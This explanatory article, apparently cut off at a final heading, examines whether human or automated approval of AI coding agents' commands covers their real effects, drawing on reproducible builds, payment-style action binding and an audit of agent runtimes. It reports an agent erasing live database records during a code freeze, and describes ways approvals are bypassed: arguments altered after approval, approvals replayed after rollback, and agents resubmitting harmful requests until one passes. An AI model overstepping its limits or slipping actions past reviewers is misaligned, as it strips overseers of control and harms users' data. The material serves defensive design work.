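# Can the effects of AI agents' commands be fixed in advance, so that a review covers what happens?

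## What a reviewer approves and what then happens

An AI coding agent is a program that uses a language model to do software work. It reads a project's files, edits them, runs commands, and uses the results to choose its next step. Some of these actions have lasting effects, such as deleting a folder, sending a message or changing a row in a customer database. Many agents therefore wait for approval before such actions from a reviewer, who may be a person or another program. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 31% of developers reported using agents, as did 59% in a smaller follow-up in April 2026, according to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026).

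An approval covers what happens only if the thing the reviewer looked at settles the effects. For a shell command it often does not.

### From a model's reply to an action

A language model only produces text. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes the program around it, the harness, which turns that text into actions. The harness sends the model the task and the conversation so far. The model's reply may contain a tool call, for example a request to run a line in the shell, the program that runs typed commands. Joshi treats this call as a request, and a checker in the harness decides whether it may run without approval. If not, the harness shows an approval request and waits. After approval, it runs the line, sends the output back to the model, and the loop starts again.

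Anthropic's documentation for its agent Claude Code includes a sample approval request. It contains a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command `npm test`, a notice that the command requires approval, and four possible answers, one of which gives standing permission for similar commands. Commands that only read data, such as one that lists a folder, normally run without a prompt.

Products differ in which actions need approval. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes how its agent Codex runs commands inside a sandbox, in which the operating system limits where commands can write and whether they can reach the network. By default, Codex works within those limits without asking, and it needs approval to go beyond them. The request goes to the user, unless a setting is changed to send it to a second AI agent for review. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for scientific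 computing, by default lets its agents edit the user's own project folders freely but requires confirmation for every workflow submission.

What a reviewer sees depends on the kind of action. A patch is a set of edits to files, which the reviewer can read as a diff, a list of the lines removed and added. OpenAI advises treating a patch like any colleague's proposed change. The diff shows the whole change to the files, but not what the new code will do when it runs. A shell command is a line of text that may start programs whose code doesn't appear in it. A deployment makes a new version of the software available to its users. An agent usually starts one with a single command or a call to a hosting service, so the reviewer sees only the few words that start a long procedure.

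People who review an agent's patches carefully do not always review its commands as carefully. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 61% of the respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code still often approved at least one type of action without a close look.

### One command, two projects

Many projects use a tool called `make`, which reads a file named Makefile in the project's folder. The Makefile lists targets, which are names for tasks, and the commands to run for each one. Typing `make clean` runs whatever commands the Makefile lists under "clean". In the example in GNU's manual page *Rules for Cleaning the Directory*, these commands delete a compiled text editor and the intermediate files from compiling it. GNU's *Standard Targets for Users* advises people who write Makefiles that "clean" should delete the files that building normally creates, but not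 the files that record the configuration. `make` does not enforce this convention.

In the main example of *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to remove the build products and recompile. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, where `&&` means that the second part runs only if the first succeeds. The example compares two projects that differ only in their Makefiles. In one, the clean target deletes `build/`, the folder of compiled output, and the second part of the command creates it again. In the other, the clean target deletes `src/`, which holds the source code, and `.git/`, where the version control system Git keeps the project's history.

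The command is the same in both projects, so a reviewer who sees only its text cannot tell which effect it will have, however carefully they read it. Approving it lets it destroy the source code in one project, while rejecting it blocks harmless work in the other.

The reviewer could open the Makefile, but a Makefile can call a script that calls a compiled program, which nobody can read as text. While testing Caper, their own approval system, Wu, Chen and colleagues found a case in which the user asked the agent to deploy a project into another directory by running a compiled tool, and the tool also replaced the contents of a source file with a comment. In a second case, the user asked for a database migration, a change to the structure of a database, with `make migrate`, which also deleted three tables. Both commands were exactly what the user had requested, and Claude Code's automatic approver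 allowed them.

Human reviewers work from similarly little information. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. Of these, 31.8% check the file that the request names, and 25.2% focus on the command or title. A request to run `make clean && make` names no file to check. One interviewee had approved an action, and the agent then did something different from what they expected.

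### What the effects depend on

The example generalises to a formula:

**effects = f(command, files it reads, environment, outside state, time and chance)**

Here *f* stands for whatever the computer does with the five things in the brackets.

| Argument | What it covers | Does a typical prompt show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Command | The exact text, with its options and any file names | Yes |
| Files it reads | Programs, scripts, Makefiles, settings and data that the command opens, directly or through another program | At most a file's name |
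| Environment | The operating system, installed tool versions, current folder, access rights, and environment variables (named settings that a program inherits when it starts) | No |
| Outside state | What other machines hold: databases, websites, package registries, a colleague's latest upload | No |
| Time and chance | The clock, random numbers, the order in which parallel jobs finish | No |

How the items are divided into rows is partly a matter of taste. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026), which is about software builds, divides the same material into inputs, process and environment, and puts environment variables under process. For an approval, it matters little which row an item is in, as long as it is in one of them.

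Let *c* be the command and *x* the other four arguments. A reviewer who judges by the command alone applies some rule *d*(*c*), which gives the same verdict whenever *c* is the same, however much *f*(*c*, *x*) and *f*(*c*, *x′*) differ. This holds whether the reviewer is a person, a list of forbidden commands or an AI classifier. A developer who wrote the Makefile yesterday can judge better because she also knows part of *x*. How reliable her approval is depends on how well she remembers the file and whether anyone has changed it since.

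A command's effects can depend as much on the environment and outside state as on the files. In July 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit ran a database migration during a code freeze and erased live records of about 1,200 executives and as many companies, though a restore later worked. *Authorization you build*, a UT Austin lecture on agent approval, points out, among other gaps, that one credential opened both the development and production databases and that no human saw the exact migration before it ran. The command was `npm run db:push`, which doesn't specify the database it will change.

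The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) gives reviewers the usual advice, which is to ask before approving a command exactly which files, account or host it touches, whether it relies on a broad wildcard, and whether the operation is reversible. These are good questions, but a reviewer can't tell from the text `make clean` alone which files it will delete or whether anyone can recover them.

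Harness makers know that a command's effects can depend on files its text doesn't show, and they guard against this in some cases. Anthropic's Claude Code, for instance, prompts for approval when a command moves to a different folder and then runs Git there, because Git can execute scripts it finds in the new folder. But Claude Code stores standing permissions as rules about command text, which stay valid in later sessions anywhere in the same repository. Lasting approval of `npm test` therefore also covers whatever test script the project contains next month.

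### Reproducible, hermetic, bound

Engineers have tried for years to control parts of *x*, mostly for builds, which turn source code into a finished program. Three properties recur in this work, and people often confuse them.

A build is *reproducible*, according to Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, if anyone with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate the specified outputs bit for bit.

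A build is *hermetic* if only its declared inputs can affect the output. According to the documentation of Bazel, a build tool, such a build ignores the libraries and programs already on the machine and uses its own copies in specific versions. The documentation's definition also includes "always the same output", which makes reproducibility part of hermeticity. VirtusLab's *Non-Determinism Sources*, a guide to Bazel, uses hermeticity to mean knowing the real inputs and treats whether those inputs produce the same bytes a second time as a separate question.

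An action is *bound* to its approval if a check ensures that the action executed is the one approved. The UT Austin lecture says that a person should approve an exact effect on an exact state, never just a goal. By that standard, "approve deployment" does not approve anything in particular.

Each of these can hold without the other two. Take a script that packs a folder of files into an archive for release.

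Suppose the script uses whatever compression program it finds on the machine. On the team's standard machine image it produces the same bytes every time, so it is reproducible in that environment. It is not hermetic, because it doesn't declare the compression program, and a machine with another version may produce a different archive. It is also not bound if nobody checks that the script that runs is the one the reviewer read.

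Sealing the script in a container that holds only its declared files and tools keeps out undeclared inputs, but the output can still change from run to run. If the script compresses several files at once and adds each to the archive as soon as it is compressed, the order of the files can vary, and so can the archive's bytes. Arko and Asad list varying order in parallel builds among the common reasons builds do not repeat. VirtusLab gives a simpler example, a rule that writes today's date into a file, though one may argue that the clock is an undeclared input.

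This combination is common in practice. Nix is a package manager that builds software from explicitly declared inputs. A study reviewed in *Nix* (2026) found that Nix's build environments were reproducible in 99.99% of cases. When the same researchers rebuilt 709,816 Nix packages for *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025), 69% of the packages from 2017 and 91% of those from 2023 came out identical bit for bit.

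With binding alone, a launcher might check, just before it starts the script, that the script is byte for byte the approved one. If that script downloads the latest version of a licence text and stamps the archive with the time, the reviewer still could not have known what would be in the archive. Conversely, a sealed and perfectly repeatable build can be of the wrong version.

### Digests and the check-to-use gap

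Checking any of these properties requires finding out whether two things are the same, which engineers do by comparing digests. A digest is a short value that a program computes from data. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit digest from input of any size. The same data always gives the same digest, and in practice changing even one byte gives a different one. People who rebuild software compare digests of the output, and Bazel uses digests to detect changed inputs. In the UT Austin design, the reviewer approves a written record of the intended action, with its targets, values and timing, and the system does not execute the action if the record's digest has changed since approval.

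A digest covers only the bytes that went into it. The digest of `make clean && make` is the same in both of the projects above. If the two Makefiles are included, the digests differ, but a reviewer still can't tell from them which project is about to lose its source code. A digest can also be too strict, because an extra space changes it even though the command still does the same thing. Canonicalization is meant to prevent this by rewriting equivalent forms into one agreed form before comparing them.

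Something a program has checked can also change before the program uses it, making the result of the check invalid. MITRE's *CWE-367*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes this problem. Security engineers call it TOCTOU, for "time of check to time of use", and a plainer name is "check-to-use gap". In one of MITRE's examples, a program checks whether a user may write to a file and then opens the file by name, but by then the name may refer to another file.

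Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, find the same pattern between an agent's steps. The agent reads a state in one tool call and acts on it in the next, assuming it has not changed. An attacker can change the state between the two calls, and so can an ordinary outside process.

While a command waits for a person's approval, the files it uses can change. Suppose a reviewer reads the Makefile at 10:00 and finds it harmless, a colleague's update replaces the file at 10:05, and the reviewer approves the command at 10:10. The command now does something other than what the reviewer checked. A check on the command text alone would miss this, because the text is the same. A check that also covers the Makefile, made just before execution, would catch the change, although the file could still change in the short time before `make` opens it.

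### Four views

People who build and study AI agents disagree about how to deal with commands whose effects may differ from what a reviewer approved. Some would fix every input, so that a reviewed command has only one possible outcome. Others would tie the approval to the exact action and refuse to run it if the command, its targets or the state it relies on no longer match what the reviewer saw. A third group would run the command first in a private copy, show the reviewer the effects, and only then keep or discard them. A fourth group expects reviewers to miss things whatever they see, and would therefore limit what the agent can reach.

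## The view that every input should be fixed: lessons from reproducible builds

In the formula above, a command's effects depend on the command itself and on the files, the environment, the outside state and the clock's reading, most of which the reviewer never sees. Some engineers would fix all four of these inputs. If they are the same on every run, the command can have only one outcome, so someone can run it once, inspect the result and expect the same result next time. Approving the command together with a record of its inputs then amounts to approving that result.

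The inputs to a shell command are generally hard to list. The Reproducible Builds project has worked on this problem for software builds since 2015, and Nix's developers have worked on it for longer. Their experience is the best evidence of what fixing inputs can achieve.

### Checking a binary against its source

Programmers write and review source code, but users usually run a binary, the file that a build makes from the source. Lamb (2026), a developer in the Reproducible Builds project, points out that anyone can inspect the source of free software, yet almost all software reaches its users as ready-made binaries. An attacker who controls the build machine can add code that appears nowhere in the source. According to Pohl, Novák and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, attackers interfered with the automated build of ultralytics, a widely used Python package for computer vision. The published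 package then did things that its public source did not, so reviewers of that source would have found nothing wrong.

The remedy is for other people to build the same source on their own machines and compare their binaries' digests with that of the published one. An attacker would have to compromise all of those machines in the same way to escape notice. Lamb (2025) describes the aim, in *free software activities in october 2025*, as a consensus among several third parties on whether a build is sound. Malka and Engelen (2026) explain in *Lila* that a digital signature can't provide this because it identifies the builder but doesn't check what the builder made, as a rebuild does.

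All this works only if the build is reproducible, so that honest machines produce the same bytes. Pohl and colleagues require this to hold every time. No number of successful rebuilds can prove that, so testers try to make the output differ by changing the date, the folder, the number of processors and whatever else tends to cause trouble. The Reproducible Builds project lets each program's maintainers decide which parts of the environment are relevant, and asks them to keep that list as short as possible. A shorter list makes the result stronger, because someone with a quite different machine can still do the check.

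### Why two honest builds differ

Timestamps are the best-known reason that builds of the same source differ. In a C program, the compiler replaces the macro `__DATE__` with the current date, and many build tools write the time into logs or documentation. The usual remedy is to set an environment variable, `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH`, to a fixed time, often that of the last change to the source. Only tools that support the variable use this time instead of the clock's. In an experiment that Pohl and colleagues review, none of the sampled Ruby packages came out the same under varied conditions, but 97.1% did after the experimenters set up the environment with measures such as this variable. Maven, a build tool for Java, has a similar setting, but Sharma, Baudry and Monperrus (2025), in *Canonicalization for Unreproducible Builds in Java*, found ten other ways in which timestamps got into Java packages.

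Build paths cause similar trouble. The macro `__FILE__` inserts the source file's location, so a program compiled in one developer's home folder can differ from the same program compiled in another's. Builders either agree on one folder or tell the compiler to leave the path out. Nix also searches finished packages for leftover build paths.

File ordering is harder to notice. When a program lists the files in a folder, their order isn't guaranteed and can depend on how the disk stores them. A tool that processes the files in that order may give different output on two machines that hold identical files. Sorting the names first solves this, but the sorted order can depend on the locale, the machine's language and region settings. The locale also affects how programs write dates and numbers. Build scripts therefore set a fixed locale before they do anything else.

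Archives such as ZIP and TAR files store each file's modification time, owner and permissions, so two people who pack the same files can get different archives. To prevent this, the packing tool can write fixed values for this metadata, or a later step can overwrite it. In the same experiment, only 12.2% of the Python packages passed at first, and setting `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` made no difference. After the experimenters also patched the packaging tool to set predictable file permissions, 98% passed.

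Parallel builds can vary because jobs may finish in a different order each time. The thesis *Nix* gives the example of two jobs that take 5 and 10 seconds on one processor. On another processor, the second job takes only 3 seconds, so it finishes first. Builders can collect the results and sort them before writing anything, or run the order-sensitive step one job at a time.

Many programming languages store certain tables in an unpredictable order, some compilers make up random names, and some tools stamp every output with a random identifier. Sorting helps with the tables, and a fixed starting value for the random number generator helps with the rest. But some programmers want the randomness. Reproducible Builds (2026) describes Rust programs that embed random bytes at build time as a secret that protects against a kind of denial-of-service attack. One of the project's developers objected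 that most users download the same ready-made binary, so the secret is public anyway.

Pohl and colleagues sort the remedies into two kinds. One controls the inputs and tools before the build, and the other overwrites the varying parts of the output afterwards. Overwriting requires no control over the build machine, but it doesn't work when the build has downloaded a different version of a library.

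### How a hermetic build works

A hermetic build applies the first approach as fully as possible. For example, the Nix recipe for htop, a program that lists what is running on a computer, specifies version 3.2.1 of the source from GitHub and gives its SHA-256 digest. The recipe also lists the other packages the build needs, such as ncurses, a library for text-based interfaces. Each of those packages has its own recipe and digests, and so on down to the compiler.

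Nix first turns the recipe into a complete build plan, called a derivation. It computes a digest of the inputs and includes it in the output folder's name, so the name is known before the build starts. Changing the source or using a newer compiler gives a different digest, so the new package goes into a different folder and the old one stays where it was.

Nix then fetches the source and stops if its digest doesn't match the one in the recipe. The build runs in a sandbox, where it can read only the declared packages, even if the machine has others installed. It also has no network access, so it can't download whatever version of a library is newest that day. Only the steps that fetch files may use the network, and the recipe specifies the digest of each result in advance.

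Using a container does not by itself fix every input. Docker, a popular container tool, builds a system image from a list of instructions, and these often install the newest available version of a package. Reproducible Builds (2026) summarises a study by Oreofe Solarin of 2,000 GitHub repositories with such lists. Only 56% produced an image. Of those, 2.7% gave identical images with the build infrastructure's settings unchanged, and about 21% did after the settings were changed.

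Nix's sandbox hides the machine's name from the build, but the build can still find out the Linux kernel version and the number of processor cores, and it can read the clock. In practice, a hermetic build is therefore isolated only from outside files and the network, so it still needs the remedies for timestamps and parallel jobs.

### Debian and Nix

Debian is a version of Linux that comes with tens of thousands of packages. A new package has to pass automatic checks before it enters "testing", the collection that becomes the next release. In May 2026, *bits from the release team* (Gevers, 2026) announced that these checks now include reproducibility. Debian's software blocks new packages it can't reproduce, and blocks updates that would make a reproducible package in testing unreproducible.

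The rule lets a package stay in testing if it was already there and already failing, and in a follow-up message Gevers told maintainers how to ask for an exception. The rule also uses the easier of two tests. Debian records the environment of each official build in a file, and the service behind the rule rebuilds the package in that environment and checks whether the same binary comes out. A separate stress test varies the conditions on purpose. Gevers argues that the easier test is the one that matters to users, because it covers the binaries they install.

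The latest figures from Reproducible Builds come from the stress test. On ordinary 64-bit PCs, 36,485 packages in testing (95.4%) are reproducible and 1,256 (3.3%) are not. Most of the rest don't build.

The best evidence for Nix is *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, which reports that the share of packages whose rebuilt binaries matched the originals rose from 69% in 2017 to 91% in 2023. The researchers chose 17 snapshots of Nix's package collection, about four months apart. In 2024 they rebuilt every package on their own machines and compared the results with the binaries that Nix's official servers had kept from the time of each snapshot. More than 99% of the packages in every snapshot still built, some after seven years.

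The rate did not rise steadily. In the June 2020 snapshot, only 6.01% of the Python packages matched, because an update to pip, Python's package installer, had changed how it compiles files. By April 2023, 98.28% matched. The rate for Perl packages stayed above 98% throughout, while the rate for Haskell packages hovered around 60% and ended lower than it began. The rate thus depends heavily on a few tools that many packages share.

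The study is less clear about the causes of the remaining failures. The researchers searched the differing files for four patterns. Dates were by far the most common, appearing in 14.8% of the packages that differed. Environment variables and unique build identifiers accounted for 2.2% each, and operating system details for 1.3%. Together the four explain 19.7% of the failures, so about four fifths have no identified cause. Most fixes were accidental. In 93 of 100 fixes chosen at random, nobody had mentioned reproducibility, and 76 were routine updates to a newer version of the software. The study does not determine how much of the success comes from Nix's sandbox and how much from the Reproducible Builds project's years of repairs to common tools.

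A reproducible package protects users only if somebody rebuilds it and publishes the result. Malka and Engelen consider this problem largely unsolved for large package collections. Their system, Lila, gathers digests from builds that people run independently, and it had received more than 150,000 reports when they described it.

### Repairing the output afterwards

If two builds differ only in ways that don't matter, one could ignore those differences instead of preventing them. Sharma and colleagues tested this on 12,283 files that had come out differently when published Java packages were rebuilt. They converted both versions of each file to a common form and compared them again.

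OSS-Rebuild, a Google tool that standardizes archive details such as file order and timestamps, made 9.48% of the pairs match. The researchers' extended version, Chains-Rebuild, also handles the descriptive files that Java build tools add, for instance by removing the name of the user who ran the build. With it, 24.72% of the pairs matched. Adding jNorm, a tool that rewrites compiled Java code, raised the total to 26.89%.

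Almost three quarters of the files still differed. More rewriting rules would be enough to remove some of these differences. Others come from the compiler, and for those it is better to fix the input. For example, one package was built with version 8 of the Java tools and rebuilt with version 11, which changed the return type in every call to a certain method in the compiled code. jNorm's developers had reported success rates of up to 99%, but they had compiled everything on one machine and changed only the Java version. On files from different machines, jNorm succeeded in 29.7% of cases.

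Canonicalization also has a risk that fixing the inputs does not, because any rule for ignoring a difference could hide a harmful change. Sharma and colleagues warn that careless rules could make different builds look the same. Chains-Rebuild deletes two kinds of descriptive file before comparing, which is safe only if no program reads those files when it runs.

### Where almost nobody can rebuild the binary

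Debian and Nix have central teams that care about reproducibility. Results elsewhere are much worse, including in a field whose security depends on it.

Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory that even the owner of the machine can't read. A hospital could send patient data to such a program on a rented server. First, the processor would send the hospital a signed digest of the program, which the hospital would compare with a known value. But a match shows only that the expected binary is running. To learn whether the binary contains a back door, somebody has to read the source, build it and get the same digest.

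Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, examined 115 programs of this kind and reproduced ten. Outsiders could not attempt to reproduce 88 of them because the developers had not published both the source and a reference to compare with. Of the other 27, the researchers reproduced seven using the public instructions and three more after the developers supplied missing information.

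The missing information was often trivial. For Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework, it was the name of the folder where the official build ran. The instructions for Gramine, a tool for running ordinary programs in protected memory, specified a different version of Linux from the one used in the official build. Other cases were harder to fix. The developers of Ternoa, a blockchain project, no longer knew all the components in their release. Two programs created a new security certificate during every build, and a third contained a signature made with a secret key. Outsiders can't reproduce those certificates or that signature. Arch Linux, another version of Linux, had a related problem. To make its Docker image reproducible, it had to remove the package manager's keys, so the package manager doesn't work until the user sets it up.

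Wilde and colleagues also interviewed 12 developers, only one of whom treated reproducibility as a priority. Achieving it need not take a prohibitive amount of work, since one developer reported that a single employee had spent five to six weeks on it. But another said that customers lose interest once they learn what checking a build involves.

Among the non-academic projects, three of the seven that used Nix, Bazel or the similar tool Yocto were reproducible, compared with three of the 57 whose build system the researchers could not determine. The difference is statistically significant, but the tools may not have caused it. Many of the 57 had published no source or no reference, and teams that choose Nix probably already care about reproducibility.

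Dietrich and White (2026) ran a broader test in *No Snake Oil*, using two automatic rebuilding tools on 10,449 releases of popular Python packages without compiled parts. The tools produced a package for 68.0% and 56.5% of the releases, respectively. Of those packages, 15.4% and 19.1% were identical to the published file, so each tool exactly reproduced roughly one release in ten.

When researchers knew the source and the build environment, the rates were much higher, at 98% for Python packages in the experiment that Pohl and colleagues review and 98.28% in Nix. Dietrich and White's tools had to work out both from what the developers had left behind, and often guessed wrong. For one version of a package called freezegun, a tool chose the source as it stood just before the developers changed the version number, and so built version 1.5.1 instead of 1.5.2. The samples differ, so the rates are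 not strictly comparable, but a gap this wide suggests that most of the failures come from inputs that nobody recorded, and only a few from chance during the build. This supports the view that every input should be fixed, provided that people record the inputs at the time, because reconstructing them years later is much harder.

Dietrich and White also expect that engineers would soon ignore a tool that raised an alarm for every rebuild that wasn't identical, because more than four out of five would trigger one. They therefore wrote a program that disregards differences which can't affect how a package behaves, such as the version of a standard packaging tool. Among the rebuilds whose source they could match to the published package, it classified 60.2% and 78.9% as equivalent. People have checked the program's rules by hand but haven't formally proved them correct.

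### What a matching digest proves

When an independent rebuild gives the published digest, the binary is what those build tools produce from that source. If everybody uses the same compromised compiler, the rebuilds all match even though they are all bad. The computer scientist Ken Thompson described this danger in his Turing Award speech.

A match doesn't show that the source is harmless. If a reviewer overlooks a back door in it, every honest rebuilder will reproduce the back door. Fixing the inputs makes reading the source worthwhile, because the reading then applies to what users run, but somebody still has to read it well. Likewise, a list of input digests for an agent's command guarantees that the Makefile is the one the reviewer saw, but not that the reviewer understood it.

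A matching digest also doesn't show what the program will do when it runs. A build's inputs are unusually easy to fix because it only reads files and writes other files, and a recipe can record nearly everything that influences it. The finished program may read a customer database, fetch prices from another company's server and send emails. An agent that deploys it also acts on machines whose state the recipe doesn't record. If a reviewer tests the program on Monday and its digest is the same on Friday, the program hasn't changed, but the database may hold different customers.

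## The view that approval should be tied to the exact action

Nobody can stop a live database from changing between review and execution, so some engineers restrict the approval instead. Each approval is valid for one action, exactly as the reviewer saw it, and the agent has to ask again if any detail changes.

Tying approval to the exact action takes far less work than a hermetic build, because nobody has to find everything that could influence a command. The system only has to record the approved action and compare it with the one about to run. An unnecessary refusal leads to one more approval request. European law already requires something similar for online payments.

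### Payment codes

A one-time code from a customer's phone shows the bank that somebody with access to the phone agreed to something, but not what they agreed to. If the code isn't linked to a particular payment, a thief who tricks the customer into revealing the code can use it to send a different sum to a different account.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) ties approval of remote electronic payments, where the risk of fraud is higher, to the amount and the payee. Article 5 requires the bank to tell the payer both and to protect the information shown from tampering. The authentication code must be specific to both, and a change to either makes it invalid. The regulation calls this dynamic linking and does not prescribe a technology for it.

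The code covers only the details that the rule lists. For a batch of payments, for example, the code has to be specific to the total and the payees, but the article doesn't mention how the total is divided among them. For a single payment, the amount and the payee are nearly everything the payer cares about. An agent's action can have many more details, so whoever designs the approval has to decide which ones to include.

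### One deletion, step by step

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) applies the payment rule to agents. In its system, Agent Step-Up (ASU), the agent can't use its tools directly and must send each tool call to a gateway. The gateway is a program that runs on a separate machine and holds the passwords and keys the tools need. The user approves actions on a phone that stores a passkey, a secret signing key that many websites accept instead of a password.

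Suppose an agent is tidying a project in the folder `/work/shop` and wants to delete an old log file.

1. The agent calls the deletion tool with the path `logs/old.txt`. It may add an explanation in its own words.
2. The gateway turns the call into a structured description. This contains the tool, the kind of effect (a deletion), the arguments and every target, with the path written out in full as `/work/shop/logs/old.txt`. It also contains the user, the session, the agent, and the times of issue and expiry. The agent's explanation is not part of it. If the call has an argument that the tool doesn't define, the gateway rejects it.
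3. The gateway rewrites the description in a canonical form, with fixed rules for such things as the order of the fields, and computes its digest: **h = SHA-256(canonical description)**.
4. A policy decides whether to allow the call, deny it or ask the user. Here it asks. The gateway stores the description and gives the agent nothing but an identifier for the pending approval.
5. The user's phone shows a card that the gateway has generated from the description, with the full path of the file.
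6. If the user approves, the phone signs a second digest: **c = SHA-256(label, h, identifier, one-time number, g)**. The label marks the version of the protocol, and *g* is empty unless the user also grants a standing permission. The expiry time is in the description, so the signature covers it through *h*.
7. The agent repeats its request with the identifier. The gateway marks the approval as used, in a way that can succeed only once, and executes the description it stored in step 4.

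Suppose that, after the user has approved, the agent repeats the call with the path `logs`, which would delete the whole folder. The gateway computes the digest of the new call, finds that it differs from *h*, and returns an error without deleting anything. It does this whether an attacker, a bug or the model itself changed the path. To delete the folder, the agent needs a new approval, and the new card will show the folder's path. If the agent sends only the identifier, the gateway deletes `old.txt`, because it runs the approved call and takes no instructions from the second request. If the agent then tries to use the approval again, the gateway refuses.

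The description contains the file's path but not its contents. If a colleague saves something important in `old.txt` while the request is waiting, the gateway will still delete the file. The design taught at UT Austin covers some such cases by adding conditions to the record that the reviewer approves, such as the digest of a file or the latest commit on a Git branch. The system checks these conditions again immediately before it acts. If one no longer holds, it stops and prepares a new request. Approvals in the lecture's example expire after 15 minutes.

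Standing permissions are narrower in ASU than in Claude Code, where lasting approval of `npm test` covers whatever the test script later contains. If the user ticks "allow similar", the gateway fixes every argument at its approved value, except for a few that it explicitly leaves open, such as an amount up to a limit. It never leaves paths, recipients, accounts or web addresses open, so a standing permission for the log file would not cover any other file. The permission applies to one tool in one session, expires, and allows a limited number of uses.

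### What the design guarantees

Kodathala and colleagues checked a model of the protocol with Tamarin, a program that proves properties of security protocols or finds attacks on them. Tamarin proved that each approval leads to at most one execution. It also proved, under three assumptions, that whenever an action executes, the user approved that same action beforehand. The first assumption is that the user decides from the card and not from the agent's explanation. The second is that nobody else registers a passkey in the user's name first. The third is that the page on the phone shows the description whose digest it asks the phone to sign, because a passkey signs whatever the page passes to it and displays nothing itself. When the researchers dropped any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack.

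They also ran simulated trials in which programs played the human reviewers. For comparison, one version of the system used approvals that covered a whole run or session. Changed arguments and reused approvals got past that version every time, but never got past ASU. The researchers had expected this, since an approval that doesn't name an action can be used for any action. The protection also adds little delay. On a laptop, the gateway took about 3.5 milliseconds to answer a call that needs approval and about as long to verify the signature.

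The trials give less support for using a phone. A confirmation on the agent's own machine, generated from the same description, did as well in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed only because that version offered no standing permissions. But no trial included an attacker who controlled the machine's screen, which is the danger the phone is meant to remove. The phone's signature also lets an outsider check later what the user approved. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, similarly proposes a signed approval of one exact action as a record that others can check without relying on the company that runs the agent.

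Binding doesn't help when the user approves the wrong action, which is why the gateway, not the agent, writes the card. It also doesn't stop an agent from asking repeatedly. ASU limits the number of requests, but an agent that kept sending harmful ones still got one past a simulated reviewer in 45% to 60% of trials. Those percentages depend on the researchers' assumption about how often a reviewer misses a harmful request. And binding doesn't cover actions that the policy allows without approval.

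### Microsoft's design and Faramesh

Kodathala and colleagues don't claim to have invented binding. They tested earlier designs, including Google's protocol for payments by agents, which rejected every attempt to change the amount or the payee.

Microsoft uses a more general design in its open-source software for controlling agents, announced in *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*. The specification, accepted in June 2026, ties each approval to a digest of the whole action, allows each approval to be used only once, and requires the software to refuse to execute if any check fails. A language model may give advice, but its output can't replace a required human approval. Kodathala and colleagues rate this design the strongest of the outside designs they tested. When they changed an action after approval, the software refused to run it. Their reservations were that it doesn't limit the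 number of pending requests, and that a program in another programming language may compute a different digest for certain numbers.

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a system that canonicalizes an agent's requests, so that different ways of writing a request count as the same action. In one example, an agent asks three times to send the same email. The second request has its fields in a different order, and the third has an extra empty field and a space at the end of the message. Faramesh gives all three the same digest.

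The program that carries out actions then accepts only a signed permit for that digest. The permit also records the policy version and a digest of the system's state, and becomes invalid if either changes. Faramesh thus ties approval to some conditions outside the command, as the UT Austin design does. Fatmi tested a prototype on a single workstation, where none of 50,000 attempts to act under an outdated policy succeeded.

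As with the rebuilt Java packages, such rules can go too far. Dropping a space at the end of an email does no harm, but dropping one from a file name could make two different files look like one.

### The audit of ten agent runtimes

Developers usually build an agent on a runtime, a library that passes messages between the model and the tools and can pause the agent for approval. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten runtimes to find out whether the action that executes is the one that was approved. They ran test programs on nine of them, with a stub in place of the language model, and read the released code of the tenth, OpenClaw. CrewAI and AutoGen each have both a general way to ask a human for input and a specific approval step. The researchers assessed these two mechanisms separately, so their results have twelve rows.

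They could measure binding in eight of the rows. They left out smolagents, which has no approval mechanism, and OpenClaw, because they hadn't run it. They also judged that binding doesn't apply to the general input functions of CrewAI and AutoGen.

A paused agent's saved state records what it has done and what it is waiting to do. A runtime failed if anyone able to use its documented resume function could change what was executed. The result was partial if this required write access to where the state is stored. Changes made by the approver didn't count against a runtime. Three rows passed, one was partial and four failed.

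| Runtime | Can the action change after approval? | Can the approval be used twice? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | No, it rejects changed arguments | Yes, after a rollback |
| AutoGen, code approval | No, it runs exactly the approved code | No, it asks again each time |
| MCP Python SDK | No, the arguments stay on the server | Not applicable |
| Google ADK | Only with write access to the stored state | Yes, after a rollback |
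| LangGraph | Yes, it runs whatever arguments are in the state when it resumes | Yes, after a rollback |
| Agno | Yes, for the same reason | Yes, after a rollback |
| Pydantic AI | Yes, it takes the arguments from a message history that the caller supplies | Yes, after a rollback |
| CrewAI, approval step | Yes, later code can alter them (rated low severity) | No, it asks again each time |

A rollback restores an earlier saved state, for example after a crash. In five rows, the restored state still contained the approval, so the runtime executed the same action again. If the action deletes `old.txt`, running it again could delete a new file that somebody has since saved under that name. This can happen because these runtimes store an approval as a simple mark in the state, without a one-time number or an expiry time. ASU keeps its record of used approvals on the gateway, where restoring the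 agent's state doesn't affect it.

Thirty-two other results came from reading source code or documentation, and the researchers excluded them from the counts. They include all the results on how a runtime displays a request and whether it leaves a record that outsiders can verify. On the second point, the researchers found no runtime that produces a signed approval. They wrote test procedures for three commercial coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, but didn't run them, so the audit provides no evidence about those products.

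The four failures also matter less for some users. The researchers assume that an attacker may control the agent and the machine it runs on. In a company where only one trusted service can resume a paused agent, a changed argument would have to come from a fault in that service. The audit covers each runtime's documented approval function, and a careful team can add the missing checks itself. Still, the three runtimes that passed show that a runtime can bind approvals to the exact action by default, and a developer who only adds a pause to an agent may not get this protection.

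### OpenClaw's rules for commands

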